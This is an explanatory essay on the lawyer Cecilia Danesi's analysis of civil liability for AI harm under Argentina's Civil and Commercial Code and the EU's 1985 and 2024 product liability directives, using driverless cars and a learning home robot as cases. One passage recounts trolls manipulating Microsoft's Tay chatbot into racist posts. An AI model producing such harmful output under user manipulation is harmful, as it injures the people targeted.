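# Cecilia Danesi on civil liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence

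## Danesi's work and the liability rules it relies on

Civil liability is the part of private law that determines who must compensate a person who has suffered harm. Its rules developed to deal with harm caused by careless people and by dangerous or badly made things. An artificial intelligence (AI) system fits neither category well, because it can act without anyone directing each step and can keep changing after its maker sells it. Cecilia Danesi, an Argentine lawyer, has worked on this problem since 2016, first under Argentine law and later under European Union law.

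### Training, posts and writings

Danesi took her law degree at the University of Buenos Aires and then a master's in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, at the University of Girona in Spain. In 2026 she is co-director of a master's degree in the ethical governance of AI at the Pontifical University of Salamanca, according to the university's summer-school programme, *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). A course guide from the same university gives the subject of her Girona thesis as harm caused by AI, with autonomous vehicles as the case, and lists obligations, tort law, and AI and law as the courses she has taught in Buenos Aires. The law of obligations covers debts of every kind and treats a duty to compensate as one of them, with a creditor and one or several debtors. That training shows in her articles, which deal much more with who the debtors are than with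 whether a machine could be at fault.

Her first publications on liability concern road accidents. In a 2016 article on Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code, which took effect in 2015, she argued that the Code's phrase "circulation of vehicles" was broad enough to cover technologies not yet invented. A 2017 chapter with Germán Hiralde Vega covers the duty to prevent harm, which the Code places on everyone. Danesi uses both ideas in *Inteligencia artificial y responsabilidad civil* (2018), an article that applies the existing Argentine rules to driverless cars. A 2020 chapter, in a series she edits, has a short section on who is liable for harm caused by AI and longer sections on personal data and gender bias. In 2021 she wrote in English on AI and women's rights, and in 2022 she published a book, *El imperio de los algoritmos* ("The empire of algorithms").

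Danesi's longest treatment of liability is *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho del Consumo*, her doctoral thesis for the University of Salamanca (not the Pontifical University of Salamanca) and the University of Perugia. It is about the 1985 Directive, the European law on liability for defective products. She recalls that when she began working on AI and harm in 2016, there was almost nothing to read, and what existed was technical and in English. She turned to the Directive in 2019 and finished the thesis no earlier than late January 2023, the date of the latest sources she consulted. She writes that she was unsure at first whether the Directive needed reform or whether judges could stretch its existing words far enough, but that by the end she had no doubt reform was unavoidable.

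In many places, the public copy of the thesis replaces the text with the note "No apto publicación" (not suitable for publication). The missing text includes most of the analysis of biased algorithms as a product defect, the solutions to problems of proof, much of the discussion of software updates, and the closing list of reforms. A page of conclusions states some results in one line each, such as that the law urgently needs to lighten the victim's burden of proof, but doesn't give the reasoning. Most of Danesi's commentary on the European Commission's 2022 proposal to replace the Directive is included, so her view of the reform is better documented than her view of the law it replaces. Her later book, *Derechos del consumidor en la encrucijada de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), names the same two academic directors, Eugenio Llamas Pombo and Lorenzo Mezzasoma, and is probably the published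 version of the thesis.

### Fault-based and strict liability

Suppose a pressure cooker bursts in a friend's kitchen and scalds a guest. Under fault-based liability, the friend pays only if he acted carelessly or on purpose, for example by using the cooker when he knew the valve was blocked. If he looked after it properly, the guest bears the loss. Under strict liability, he pays however careful he was, because his cooker hurt her. He avoids liability only if he can point to an outside cause.

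Danesi thinks fault-based liability suits AI poorly. To find the system itself at fault, a court would have to reproach a thing for its conduct, which she finds strange to say the least. Argentine law also treats an act as voluntary only if it is done with discernment, intention and freedom. The people around the machine can still be at fault, such as a company that skipped its tests, but the victim's practical difficulty is finding the evidence.

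The case for strict liability is that a person who creates a risk for their own benefit should pay when it causes harm. Danesi takes this formulation from a 2018 European Commission staff document, which also suggests that liability for autonomous machines could be compared to liability for people in one's care or liability for animals. She notes that the choice hardly matters in Argentina, because the Code makes both strict.

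### Created risk in the Argentine Code

Article 1757 of Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code makes a person strictly liable for harm caused by the risk or defect of a thing. It also covers activities that are risky because of their nature, the means people use or the circumstances in which they carry them out. Argentine lawyers call this ground of liability "created risk". Article 1769 extends the rules on things to vehicle traffic.

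The victim has to prove the harm, the part the thing played in it, and the causal link between the thing's risk or flaw and the harm. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The risk is obvious with a moving car or a burst cooker. With something inert, such as a staircase, Argentine courts usually want evidence of what made it dangerous.

Article 1758 makes the owner and the guardian liable. The guardian is whoever uses, directs and controls the thing, personally or through others, or whoever profits from it. Before the Code, Argentine jurists disagreed about what made someone a guardian, and the article settled the matter by accepting either control or profit. If the friend in the example lends his cooker to a caterer, he remains the owner and she becomes a guardian, but her kitchen assistant does not. Danesi follows the jurists Picasso and Sáenz, who hold that a guardian's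 control must be independent, which excludes anyone who handles the thing on someone else's instructions.

The owner and the guardian are concurrently liable, which means that each owes the victim the whole compensation on a separate legal ground. The owner is liable because he owns the thing, and the guardian because she controls it or profits from it. The victim may sue either or both, but she can collect only once, and she does not have to work out how much each contributed. Whoever pays can try to recover from the other, and the outcome depends on their relationship, for example the terms of a loan or a maintenance contract. Argentine law distinguishes this from ordinary joint and several liability, in which all the debtors owe on a single ground.

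Some defences remain. Owner and guardian escape if they prove that someone used the thing against their express or presumed will. Under the Code's general rules they can also show that the harm had an outside cause:

- the victim's own conduct;
- an event nobody could foresee or avoid;
- the act of a stranger for whom they do not answer, if that act was equally unforeseeable or unavoidable.

Under article 1733, the second of these defences is unavailable when the event is an ordinary hazard of the thing or activity. If an owner argues that a learning system did something unforeseeable, the claimant will reply that unforeseeable behaviour is itself the risk such a system carries.

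Article 1757 also expressly states that neither official permission to use the thing nor compliance with prevention techniques excuses liability. Danesi contrasts this with the Commission's 2018 document, which considers releasing a robot's owner from liability if they maintained it properly and kept its software up to date. In Argentina that owner would still pay full compensation, because meeting the duty to prevent harm does not discharge the separate duty to compensate for it.

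The rule holds different people liable for a risky activity: whoever carries it out, uses it or profits from it, directly or through others, unless a special law provides otherwise. This branch of the rule may matter more for AI than the one on things. Danesi mentions an autonomous trading algorithm that causes losses on a stock exchange. Article 16 of the Code limits "things" to material goods, and a program is not one, so a victim would more naturally rely on the branch on activities. The victim would then have to persuade the court that the activity was risky, which is easier for automated trading than for a spam filter. Danesi concludes that created risk is the most reasonable existing ground of liability for AI in general, given how much harm these systems can do.

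### The different test of the 1985 Directive

The scalded guest could also sue the manufacturer instead of her friend. In the European Union, Directive 85/374/EEC has governed that claim. A directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each state writes it into national law, a step called transposition. Article 4 requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between the two.

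This too is strict liability, since a producer cannot escape it by showing that it took every care. Unlike liability for created risk, however, it requires a defect. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. The test is what the general public may expect, not what the particular victim expected. A kitchen knife, for example, is dangerous but not defective for that reason. Danesi cites a judgment from Valencia about a pressure cooker that exploded, in which the court found the product defective and held the company liable because the instructions gave no warning about cleaning and maintenance.

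Danesi wants to keep this requirement. She objects to reading the Directive so that any harm from a system's unpredictable behaviour makes the producer liable, because liability would then require only causation and not a defect, as under Argentina's article 1757. In her view, producers would face a huge increase in liability and lose the incentive to develop the technology. She gives no figures for that effect, and it is the weakest step in her argument. She objects just as firmly to the opposite reading, which would let a producer plead unpredictability as an excuse, because it would leave victims with nothing. She thinks liability without a defect is too heavy for European producers, but she recommended it for AI in Argentina in 2018, where article 1758 places it on owners and guardians instead.

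### Five traits that strain the rules

In her conclusions Danesi picks out five characteristics of AI as the ones with most effect on the law:

- Autonomy: the system can take decisions without any outside control or command, so there may be no human act at the moment of harm for a court to judge.
- Openness to changes: it needs updates and improvements to keep working, and because it can receive them it can also receive malicious content.
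- Self-learning: it goes on learning from its surroundings, with the result that two units of the same design may come to behave differently, and a fault in one proves little about the other.
- Opacity: it is a "black box", and outsiders cannot see how it works.
- Inexplicability: with some models it is hard to justify the path that led to a decision.

The last two traits can occur separately. A company may keep a simple scoring rule secret, and a court can fix that by ordering disclosure. But even if the company discloses an entire neural network, a model that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings, it may still be impossible for anyone to explain why the model decided as it did. Danesi makes a related distinction between technical and legal obstacles to explanation. The legal obstacles she names are owners who use intellectual property rules to avoid explaining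 their systems, and the absence of any law requiring them to be transparent.

All five hinder a claim under the Directive more than one under article 1757. The Directive requires a victim to identify a defect, for which she generally needs some idea of what went wrong inside the product. She can often do without that knowledge under article 1757, because she has only to show that a risky thing injured her.

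### From the 1985 Directive to the 2024 Directive

The product liability texts follow one another like this:

- 25 July 1985: the European Community adopts the original Directive. Italy transposes it in 1988. Spain joins the Community in 1986 but considers its own consumer law of 1984 good enough, and transposes only in 1994.
- 28 September 2022: the Commission publishes its proposal for a replacement, together with the AI liability proposal, a separate text on fault-based claims.
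- 23 October 2024: the European Parliament and the Council adopt the replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853.
- 9 December 2026: the deadline for transposition, and the date that divides the old rules from the new.

Spanish jurists disagree about how new the result is. González Cabrera, who teaches commercial law in Las Palmas, describes it as a decisive advance on a text almost four decades old. Carrasco Perera (2024), a civil-law professor, considers the regime only partly new in *Una nueva directiva de responsabilidad por daños causados por defectos de productos*.

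The 2024 Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. A household robot sold in November 2026 that hurts someone in 2030 therefore falls under the 1985 rules. Danesi's analysis of those rules will stay relevant as long as such products remain in use.

Spain and Italy face the same deadline for transposition. A 2025 Spanish conference programme from Eventos Jurídicos described Spain's transposition as still to be done. Delay disadvantages victims, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private manufacturer. If a state is late, its judges have to apply the old national law and interpret it, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive.

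## A driverless car that injures someone in Argentina

Danesi's 2018 article discusses machines in general before turning to cars. She uses the Argentine Code to answer each of the questions about liability in that year's European Commission staff document. Danesi argues that the document's two analogies, with people in someone's care and with animals, both lead to strict liability in Argentina under articles 1756 and 1759.

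The comparison with a tutor is not exact, because a tutor can escape liability under article 1756 by proving that it was impossible to prevent the harm, and a car owner has no such defence under article 1757. Other Argentine jurists reject the analogies altogether. Wagner (2025) reports that scholars quickly discarded both, and Gianfelici (2024), in *La regulación de los daños causados por la Inteligencia Artificial*, objects that an AI system is a thing, so rules written for children cannot apply to it. Danesi's argument does not need the analogies, because the Code already has a rule for risky things.

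Danesi considers fault ill-suited to machines. She also examines whether careful owners should be liable. The Commission document discusses excusing them, but article 1757 does not excuse them. Even according to that document, a robot may cause harm after flawless use and upkeep. If upkeep were a defence, the victim would lose her claim against the owner when the accident resulted from the machine's autonomy rather than anyone's neglect.

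### Automation levels and the driver

Danesi uses a six-level scale for cars from Spain's traffic authority. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at levels 1 and 2 the system helps. At level 3 the system does all the driving but relies on the driver to take over when prompted. A level 4 car can manage even if the driver does not take over, and a level 5 car drives itself in all circumstances and may have no pedals or steering wheel.

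Danesi applies the rules for ordinary cars unchanged up to level 3, because the driver still has an active role. Even at level 3, the person at the wheel must stay alert for the system's request to take over. SAE International, the engineers' association behind the most widely used version of the scale, draws the line between levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over the whole driving task. In a paper for the 2024 national civil-law conference, collected in *Comisión N° 3 Derecho de Daños* (2024), Florencia Bollatti, who works at an appeal court in Córdoba, also finds the biggest jump there. She notes that a level 4 car drives itself only in defined and controlled surroundings. Danesi is less careful on this point, and her conclusion describes level 4 as working in any surroundings.

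The choice of line matters most in countries where the driver is the main defendant. Danesi gives Spain as an example and cites the road-traffic conventions of Geneva (1949) and Vienna (1968), which both require a driver in control of the vehicle. In Argentina the owner is strictly liable at both level 0 and level 5, so the level of automation doesn't affect a pedestrian's claim against the owner.

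The level of automation does change the position of the person in the driver's seat. At the lower levels, a careless driver is liable for his own conduct alongside the owner, whereas at levels 4 and 5 he may have done nothing a court could fault him for. The level also matters when the driver is hurt, because the defendant can argue that the driver should have taken over. According to Bollatti, Argentine lawyers disagree, even with ordinary cars, about whether a hired driver, who neither owns the car nor profits from it, is a guardian.

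Article 1769, on the "circulation of vehicles", brings all these cars under the rules on things. Danesi argues that the phrase is broad enough to cover them, citing the dictionary, which defines a vehicle as any means of transporting people or things. She also cites a 2016 judgment in which the appeal court in Azul read the phrase as wider than "traffic accidents". The court included bicycles and farm machinery, moving or not, so long as the vehicle played an active part. Bollatti reaches the same result from the national traffic law, which defines a motor vehicle as one that has an engine and moves under its own power. That definition does not mention a human driver, so it covers driverless cars.

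### The software maintainer as guardian

Besides applying existing rules to driverless cars, Danesi proposes that whoever has the duty to repair a car's software and keep it current is a guardian of the car, and is concurrently liable with the registered owner. In her view, this duty goes well beyond virus protection, because updates must also cover new roads, new signs and changes in traffic law.

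She gives two reasons, matching the two halves of the Code's definition of a guardian. First, the maintainer has control, since it can change how the car behaves, make the car obsolete, destroy it or make it more dangerous. Second, the maintainer profits from the work. The maintainer may be the car's producer or an outside company.

Legislators and other writers have mostly placed liability on the manufacturer. Danesi describes a Tennessee law under which the manufacturer assumes liability for incidents in which the automated driving system is at fault while in control. She also cites Spanish authors who would move liability from driver to producer as automation increases. Both approaches require someone to decide whether the system or the product failed. Under her proposal the victim doesn't need that decision, because a guardian is liable for the risk of the thing whether or not it was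 defective.

### A speed limit that nobody loaded

Suppose a city lowers the speed limit on an avenue from 60 to 40 kilometres an hour. The company that maintains the software of a privately owned level 4 car never adds the new limit. Some weeks later, the car is travelling at 58 when it hits a woman crossing the avenue, and a court assesses her damages at 40 million pesos.

On Danesi's view, the woman can sue the registered owner, the maintenance company or both. She must prove her injuries and the part the car played in them, but not that the speed limit was missing or that anyone was careless. Once she shows that the car intervened, a court presumes the causal link, according to Wagner. To hold the maintenance company liable, she must also prove that it was in charge of the software. That could be difficult because the defendants have the contract. Article 1735 of the Code may help, since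 it allows a judge to place the burden of proof on the party better able to meet it.

Most of the defences then fail:

- The owner shows that he paid for every update and that the car had official approval. Article 1757 rules out both excuses.
- The owner blames the maintenance company as a stranger for whom he does not answer. Leonardo Marcellino, who teaches tort law in Córdoba, deals with this defence in another of the 2024 conference papers. He would not let an owner or guardian treat a driving-system error as an unforeseeable event, or the person who programs or updates the system as an outsider.
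- The company says it could not have foreseen how the car would behave on that avenue. Article 1733 defeats this too, because out-of-date information is an ordinary hazard of a car that depends on it.

The woman's own conduct can still reduce her claim. If she crossed against a red light and the court attributes a quarter of the harm to that, the claim drops to 30 million, and each defendant is liable to her for the full 30 million. It is less settled whether hacking relieves the defendants of liability. Gianfelici would accept it as an outside cause if it was unforeseeable and unavoidable, but the claimant can answer that any car connected to a network carries a risk of being hacked.

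If there was no red light, the owner pays the victim the full 40 million. He then claims against the maintenance company and may well recover everything, because the company did not do its one relevant job. If the company had sent the new limit but he had kept the car offline for a month, he might recover much less, perhaps 10 million. The victim does not have to wait for the outcome of this claim, because the owner has already paid her.

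The owner may also want to sue the manufacturer, and skipped updates could hurt him more in that claim. Lucas Leiva Fernández, a contract-law teacher in Buenos Aires, argues in his paper for the same conference that the guardian must install updates and otherwise cannot sue the manufacturer under the warranty against hidden defects. He cites Danesi for the idea that updating falls to the guardian, but she argues the reverse, that a company becomes a guardian because updating is its job. Under his version, the duty could easily fall on the private owner.

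### The producer under article 40

Danesi allows for a separate claim against the producer under consumer law. Article 40 of the Consumer Defence Law (Law 24.240) covers harm to a consumer from the risk or defect of a thing or service. Wagner explains that the producer, manufacturer, importer, distributor, provider and seller are all liable, as is anyone who put a brand on the product. Each is liable for the whole sum, and a defendant avoids liability only by proving that the cause of the harm had nothing to do with that defendant. Wagner reads the article broadly, to include faulty updates and wrong decisions by a system that keeps learning.

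This suits a passenger in a driverless taxi, or an owner whose car injures him. The pedestrian's position is weaker, because a reform that took effect in 2015 removed people merely "exposed" to a consumer relationship from the law's definition of a consumer. Lawyers dispute whether a bystander can still rely on article 40. If she cannot, she has to show that the producer is liable under the Code, either as a guardian or as someone who carries out a risky activity. Danesi's proposal is therefore most useful to people who never bought or used the car.

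### Objections to the proposal

Bollatti rejects the view that providers and manufacturers of a car's AI systems are the car's guardians, even when the accident follows from a "decision" of the car with no human involved. Consumer law already deals with them, and she thinks courts should read the Code consistently with that law. She also fears that treating them as guardians would turn road-accident cases into product cases, with expensive disputes over faults of design or manufacture.

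The point about cost works against any rule that requires a defect, but it is weaker against Danesi, who would hold the guardian liable without one. Bollatti's stronger point is that the owner is already strictly liable to the victim, and Argentine traffic law requires motor vehicles to carry liability insurance. A second defendant helps the victim most when the policy does not cover the whole loss or the owner has no money.

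Danesi's formula makes a software company liable even for harm its software didn't cause, a problem Bollatti doesn't raise. A guardian is liable for all the harm that the thing's risk causes, whatever the source. If a tyre bursts and the car injures a pedestrian, the software company is still a guardian and owes the pedestrian full compensation, even if its software worked perfectly. It could then recover the money from the owner or the tyre maker, if they can pay. Danesi doesn't discuss such a case. Her reasons all concern power over the software, so they support liability for what the software does much better than liability for a burst tyre.

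Danesi also requires the guardian's control to be independent, a condition she takes from Picasso and Sáenz, and a contractor may not meet it. If the contractor only installs packages that the producer has written, on dates that the producer sets, it is no more a guardian than the caterer's kitchen assistant. Danesi could rely on profit instead, since the Code's definition offers control and profit as alternatives. But if payment for work on a car were enough, every garage would be a guardian of its customers' cars. Writing about risky activities, Gianfelici argues that profit creates liability only when combined with some power to direct or organise the work. The same limit makes sense for things. The guardian would then be the company that decides what the software contains, often the producer, and the contractor would be liable only for its own carelessness.

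The same reasoning makes level 4 an awkward starting point. Companies also update the software of level 2 cars remotely, and an update can make those cars safer or more dangerous. If controlling a car's software makes a company a guardian, nothing in article 1758 limits that result to cars that drive themselves.

On this account, the owner pays for harm done by a machine he can't direct. Mariano Zurueta, an appeal judge in the province of Jujuy, cites Danesi on the software guardian in *Nuevos desafíos de la responsabilidad civil ante la innovación*, and says he wants compensation for victims without excessive liability for the owner or user. The case for holding the owner liable is practical. He put the car on the road for his own benefit, and the victim can find his name in a public register. He can also insure, and can sue the company that failed him. If he weren't liable, the search for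 the right company would fall to the injured pedestrian, who knows least about it. Danesi leaves open how well the owner's claim would work against a software company that has a carefully drafted contract or is based abroad.

In *La responsabilidad por daños causados por el uso de IA*, the commercial lawyers María Paula Díaz and Cristian Mitrani propose a hybrid of strict and fault-based liability that depends on how autonomous the system is, how much its user directs it and how foreseeable the harm was. They would apply strict liability to autonomous systems, such as a car that recognises pedestrians well but cyclists badly. Fault-based liability may suit systems that a person supervises, and also cases where a developer leaves out a critical update.

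That last case is the missing speed limit. Under Díaz and Mitrani's scheme, the owner would still be strictly liable, but a claim against the maintenance company might require proof of carelessness. Carelessness is easy to prove if the limit was never loaded. It is much harder to prove if the company loaded the limit and the system misread it, since the error may then lie in a model that nobody can fully explain. Díaz and Mitrani accept that such opacity should increase the liability of the companies behind a system, which brings even their treatment of the harder case closer to strict liability. Their approach does deal better with the burst tyre.

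### The Tesla crashes

Danesi illustrates the driver's role with an accident in Florida on 7 May 2016. The driver of a Tesla Model S died when the car, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, went under a lorry turning across its path. According to the Commission document she relies on, the system worked as designed but did not recognise the side of the lorry as a threat, and the driver's failure to react pointed to excessive reliance on automation. She reports that "the competent authority" found no specific defect in Autopilot and that Tesla was therefore not liable.

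Two US agencies investigated the crash, neither of which decides who owes compensation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates causes, reported that September. It blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, but also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods. Danesi's account fits the first agency's finding but omits the second's, which was available when she wrote.

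Danesi also reports that after the crash, Tesla changed Autopilot so that it shuts off for the rest of the trip if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings. She could have used this fact, because she bases the maintainer's liability on this kind of power over a car's behaviour. Tesla had that power even though the car was only partly automated.

Tesla lost a later case in Florida. In 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo while its driver was looking for a dropped phone, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

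The verdict shows how much it matters how liability is shared, though it is not a precedent for an Argentine judge. In Florida, Tesla owed only its own percentage of the compensation, whereas under concurrent liability in Argentina the victims could have claimed the full amount from any one of the debtors.

### Argentine law since 2018

In 2025, Wagner found no Argentine statute on civil liability for AI, only general guidelines, some rules for particular public bodies and several bills. A clause in the government's original omnibus bill of December 2023 would have added "self-driving" vehicles to the traffic law. It defined them as any motor vehicle whose driving system needs no human intervention, a definition Bollatti criticises for ignoring the levels of automation. In late 2025, Díaz and Mitrani still relied on the general articles of the Code.

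The court rulings that Wagner discusses are about search engines and online marketplaces, and the judges looked for fault. The debate over driverless cars has taken place mainly in articles and at conferences, whose conclusions do not bind judges. In 2019 the national civil-law conference unanimously listed systems operated by AI among risky activities. In 2024 a majority concluded that the owner or guardian of an autonomous vehicle is strictly liable and cannot use the AI's driving errors as a defence. A majority also wanted special rules for certain kinds of AI harm, but Gianfelici thinks these rules are unnecessary because existing ones cover those harms.

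The 2024 papers are divided on Danesi's proposal. Daniel Bonino, who teaches the law of obligations in Río Cuarto, adopts it almost word for word and holds the owner and the software maintainer concurrently liable, while Bollatti excludes the providers. The majority conclusion refers only to the "owner or guardian" and does not settle whether that phrase covers the company that maintains the software.

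## A product that keeps learning after it is sold

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to hold amusing conversations on social networks. Within hours it was posting racist and xenophobic remarks, and Microsoft disabled it in less than a day. Danesi uses Tay as an example of a system that goes wrong because of what it learns after release. She reports Microsoft's explanation that trolls had set out to make the chatbot fail.

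Offensive remarks alone rarely give anyone a claim under the European directives, which mainly compensate for death, injury and damage to property. A physical accident is a better test of the rules. Suppose a family buys a home robot that fetches things and keeps learning from the people around it. At first it moves slowly and stops if anyone comes near. The children cheer whenever it hurries, and over nine months it learns to hurry, while the neighbours' robot, which is the same model, still moves slowly. Then the family's robot takes a corner at speed and knocks over a visiting grandfather, who breaks his hip.

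If the robot reached the market before 9 December 2026, the 1985 Directive governs the claim. If it reached the market on or after that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does. The 2024 Directive's original wording left out products marketed on that exact date, but a correction in May 2026 included them.

### Software as a product

The robot is clearly a product, because the 1985 Directive covers any movable item. An online chatbot is harder to classify as one. Spain's Civil Code, for instance, broadly treats anything that someone can carry from one place to another as movable, and Spanish lawyers argued over whether even programs on floppy disks qualified.

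Danesi accepts that a literal reading of "product" would exclude AI. Because consumers would then lose their protection, she proposes a broad reading and finds support for it among other jurists and in official EU documents. But this reading does not change the rest of the Directive. A judge who agrees that the robot's software is a product must still apply defences tied to the day the producer put the robot into circulation, when it was safe.

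Danesi eventually concluded that reform was unavoidable, a view many others shared. Atienza Navarro (2023) writes in *¿Una nueva responsabilidad por productos defectuosos?* that Spanish jurists had been calling for reform for years. Izquierdo Grau (2023), in *Software y algoritmos defectuosos*, and Ortiz Fernández (2024), in *La «adaptación» del derecho de daños a la inteligencia artificial*, both find the 1985 text hard to apply to products that contain AI.

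The 2022 product liability proposal counted software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treated developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Danesi agrees with the change and expects the courts to work out its limits. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), keeps the change. "Information" is still not a product, which could matter for chatbots. The directive's recitals, which explain the articles but are not binding by themselves, give e-books and bare source code as examples. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, its maker may argue that the harm came from information, and the recitals do not settle whether that argument is correct.

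The Commission also exempted free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so as not to hamper innovation and research. Gómez Ligüerre (2022), in *La Propuesta de Directiva sobre responsabilidad por daños causados por productos defectuosos*, doubts this reason because companies that sell software, or hire professionals to write it, also innovate and do research. The same reason would justify exempting them too.

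His objection defeats the Commission's reason for the exemption, but not necessarily the exemption itself. The European Parliament and Council add a second reason, that someone who gives software away non-commercially never places it on the market. They also limit the exemption's effect on victims. If the robot's maker builds a free program for speech recognition into its product, the maker is liable for defects in that program. Software that people pay for with personal data generally counts as commercial. The remaining gap affects people who download a non-commercial program themselves and are harmed by it.

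### Types of defect and the tests for them

Lawyers usually sort defects into three types, although the 1985 Directive does not mention them:

- Manufacturing defects: one item departs from its design, as when a single bottle in a batch explodes.
- Design defects: the producer follows the design, and the design is dangerous. Danesi cites a Spanish case in which a baby suffocated between the bars of a cot because the bars were wrongly spaced.
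- Information defects: the producer leaves out a warning or instruction that would have prevented or reduced the harm.

Courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, it is defective if it is less safe than the public reasonably expects. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the producer could have chosen a reasonable and safer alternative. The grandfather has a good argument under either test. People expect a home robot not to run them down, and the maker could have capped its speed regardless of what it learned. The second argument probably needs an expert witness, but a judge can assess the first without one.

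Learning makes the types of defect harder to apply. The robot left the factory as its designers intended, so it has no manufacturing defect. A design defect normally affects the whole series, yet the neighbours' robot is harmless. Danesi accepts that one unit may prove defective by design while others of the same design do not, because each learns from its own surroundings. The grandfather's best argument is that both robots share a flaw, the ability to learn to hurry without any limit, which only one household brought out.

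The grandfather could also argue under Spanish and Italian law that the robot is defective because it lacks the safety that other units of the same series normally offer. This rule suits cases like exploding bottles, but he could use it too, by comparing the robot with the one next door. The maker would reply that the two robots were identical when it sold them.

### Learning as a factor in the test

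Under the 2022 proposal, judges were to consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn after deployment". Danesi welcomes this because it gives judges an express basis for taking later learning into account. She sees the difficulty in the causal link, which is largely a problem of proof, since the harm might come from the original programming, a later update or the owner's interactions with the system.

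The European Parliament and Council kept this factor and extended it to products that "acquire new features". In their recitals, they add that the public may expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". On this view, the children's cheering does not help the maker at all, because a robot that learns from a family will also learn from its children.

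### Hackers, trolls and careless users

Under the proposal, judges also had to consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", in the English wording on EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. Danesi asks whether misuse would include downloading files from untrustworthy sites, neglecting an antivirus program or trolling a chatbot as people did with Tay. The final article refers only to foreseeable use, but a recital extends that to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Someone who puts a learning chatbot on a public social network can foresee trolls, so Microsoft's explanation would be a weak defence.

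It is harder to say how much protection a producer must build in against deliberate attack. Danesi doubts that a statute could ever set the required level, because a system that is not fully secure today may improve very quickly. She compares the problem with a supermarket's duty to protect customers from robbery, and with an Argentine Supreme Court case about a man injured by objects that fans threw at a football match. The court held that the organisers could not take the profits and leave security to the state. Danesi finds it difficult to apply that idea to digital products.

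She also asks whether a security failure is itself a defect or whether reasonable diligence is enough. She finds her answer in a recital to the proposal, which says that certain interventions do not by themselves create a presumption of defect. In the final version, those interventions are recalls and similar safety measures, so the recital does not really answer her question. The answer has to come from the defect test, under which a careful producer can still be liable if its product was less secure than the public could expect. A successful hack does not prove that the product fell below that standard.

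Once a court finds such a weakness, the hacker's involvement does not reduce the producer's liability, but the victim's negligence can, such as failing to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

### Can the producer plead unpredictability?

Article 7(b) of the 1985 Directive excuses a producer if the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. The robot's maker would rely on this because the robot was slow and safe on the day of sale, and nobody could have predicted what it would learn from nine months with this family.

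Danesi rejects the defence because strict liability makes the producer's care irrelevant and because victims would otherwise get nothing. Learning systems can behave in almost as many ways as a person can, so nobody can foresee everything they might do.

Danesi's conclusion is sound, but her first reason does not fully answer the defence. A producer who relies on article 7(b) is arguing about when the defect arose, not about whether the producer was careful. The better reply is that the defect was there from the start, because the producer sold a robot that could learn to be dangerous and put no limits on it. The 2024 recital on unexpected behaviour follows this reasoning.

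Danesi also rejects making the producer liable for every unforeseen act, since that would turn the Directive into a form of created-risk liability. She adds that a product need not adapt to every circumstance and avoid all harm just because it is "intelligent".

Suppose the grandfather had stepped backwards onto the robot while it was moving at its original slow speed. In Argentina he could sue the owner for the risk posed by a moving machine, and the dispute would be about his own conduct. Under the Directive he would first have to show what was unsafe about a slow robot, and he would probably fail.

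The 2024 wording makes the two systems less different than Danesi wanted. The victim must still prove a defect. But if the public is entitled to expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, a robot that has taught itself harmful behaviour will nearly always count as defective. The requirement will mostly protect producers against claims over behaviour that people could expect from the product.

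### Created risk in Argentina and defect in Europe

Danesi probably had not changed her mind since 2018, although her support for created risk then looks inconsistent with this. She was applying a different law in each case, and judges cannot interpret the Directive in a way that removes its express requirement of a defect. The main defendants also differ.

European law allows both positions. The European Parliament and Council leave in place national rules that impose liability on grounds other than a defect. A member state could therefore make the robot's owner strictly liable for the risk of using it, while the maker remained liable only for defects.

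Her argument about incentives is harder to reconcile with her earlier work. She notes that Argentina's consumer law repeats the created-risk rule, and that law applies to producers. In 2018 she would also have made the software maintainer a guardian, and the maintainer may be the producer. So a producer in Argentina can owe compensation even if its product has no defect. If liability without a defect discourages development in Europe, it should do so in Argentina too. Danesi could drop this argument and rely on the Directive's wording, which is enough to support her conclusion.

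### Updates, upgrades and continuing control

The 1985 Directive is based on the assumption that a product leaves the producer's control once, on a definite date. Danesi thinks that date can no longer be fixed, because a digital product continues to depend on updates from its producer. An update may fix a security flaw and also add or remove functions, which changes the product's risks. She concludes that a producer in charge of updates remains liable for defects in them.

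Danesi distinguishes updates from upgrades. An update keeps the product working as the producer promised, and an upgrade makes it do more. Producers must supply updates but not upgrades. An update may still have to include a new discovery, such as protection against a new virus. Her other example, a technical advance that lets a driverless car avoid an accident, is harder to classify. Better detection of people around corners could count as maintaining the car's promised safety or as improving it.

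The final law avoids the problem by covering any missing software that was "necessary to maintain safety", whatever it is called. If such software was missing and the product was still within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer cannot argue that the defect appeared after the sale. The same applies to defects in its software generally. In the 2022 proposal, control meant authorising someone else's component, update or modification. The European Parliament and Council added the mere ability to supply updates, so the robot's maker is still in control in the ninth month.

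The law does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer is liable if the lack of a safety update makes its product defective and someone gets hurt.

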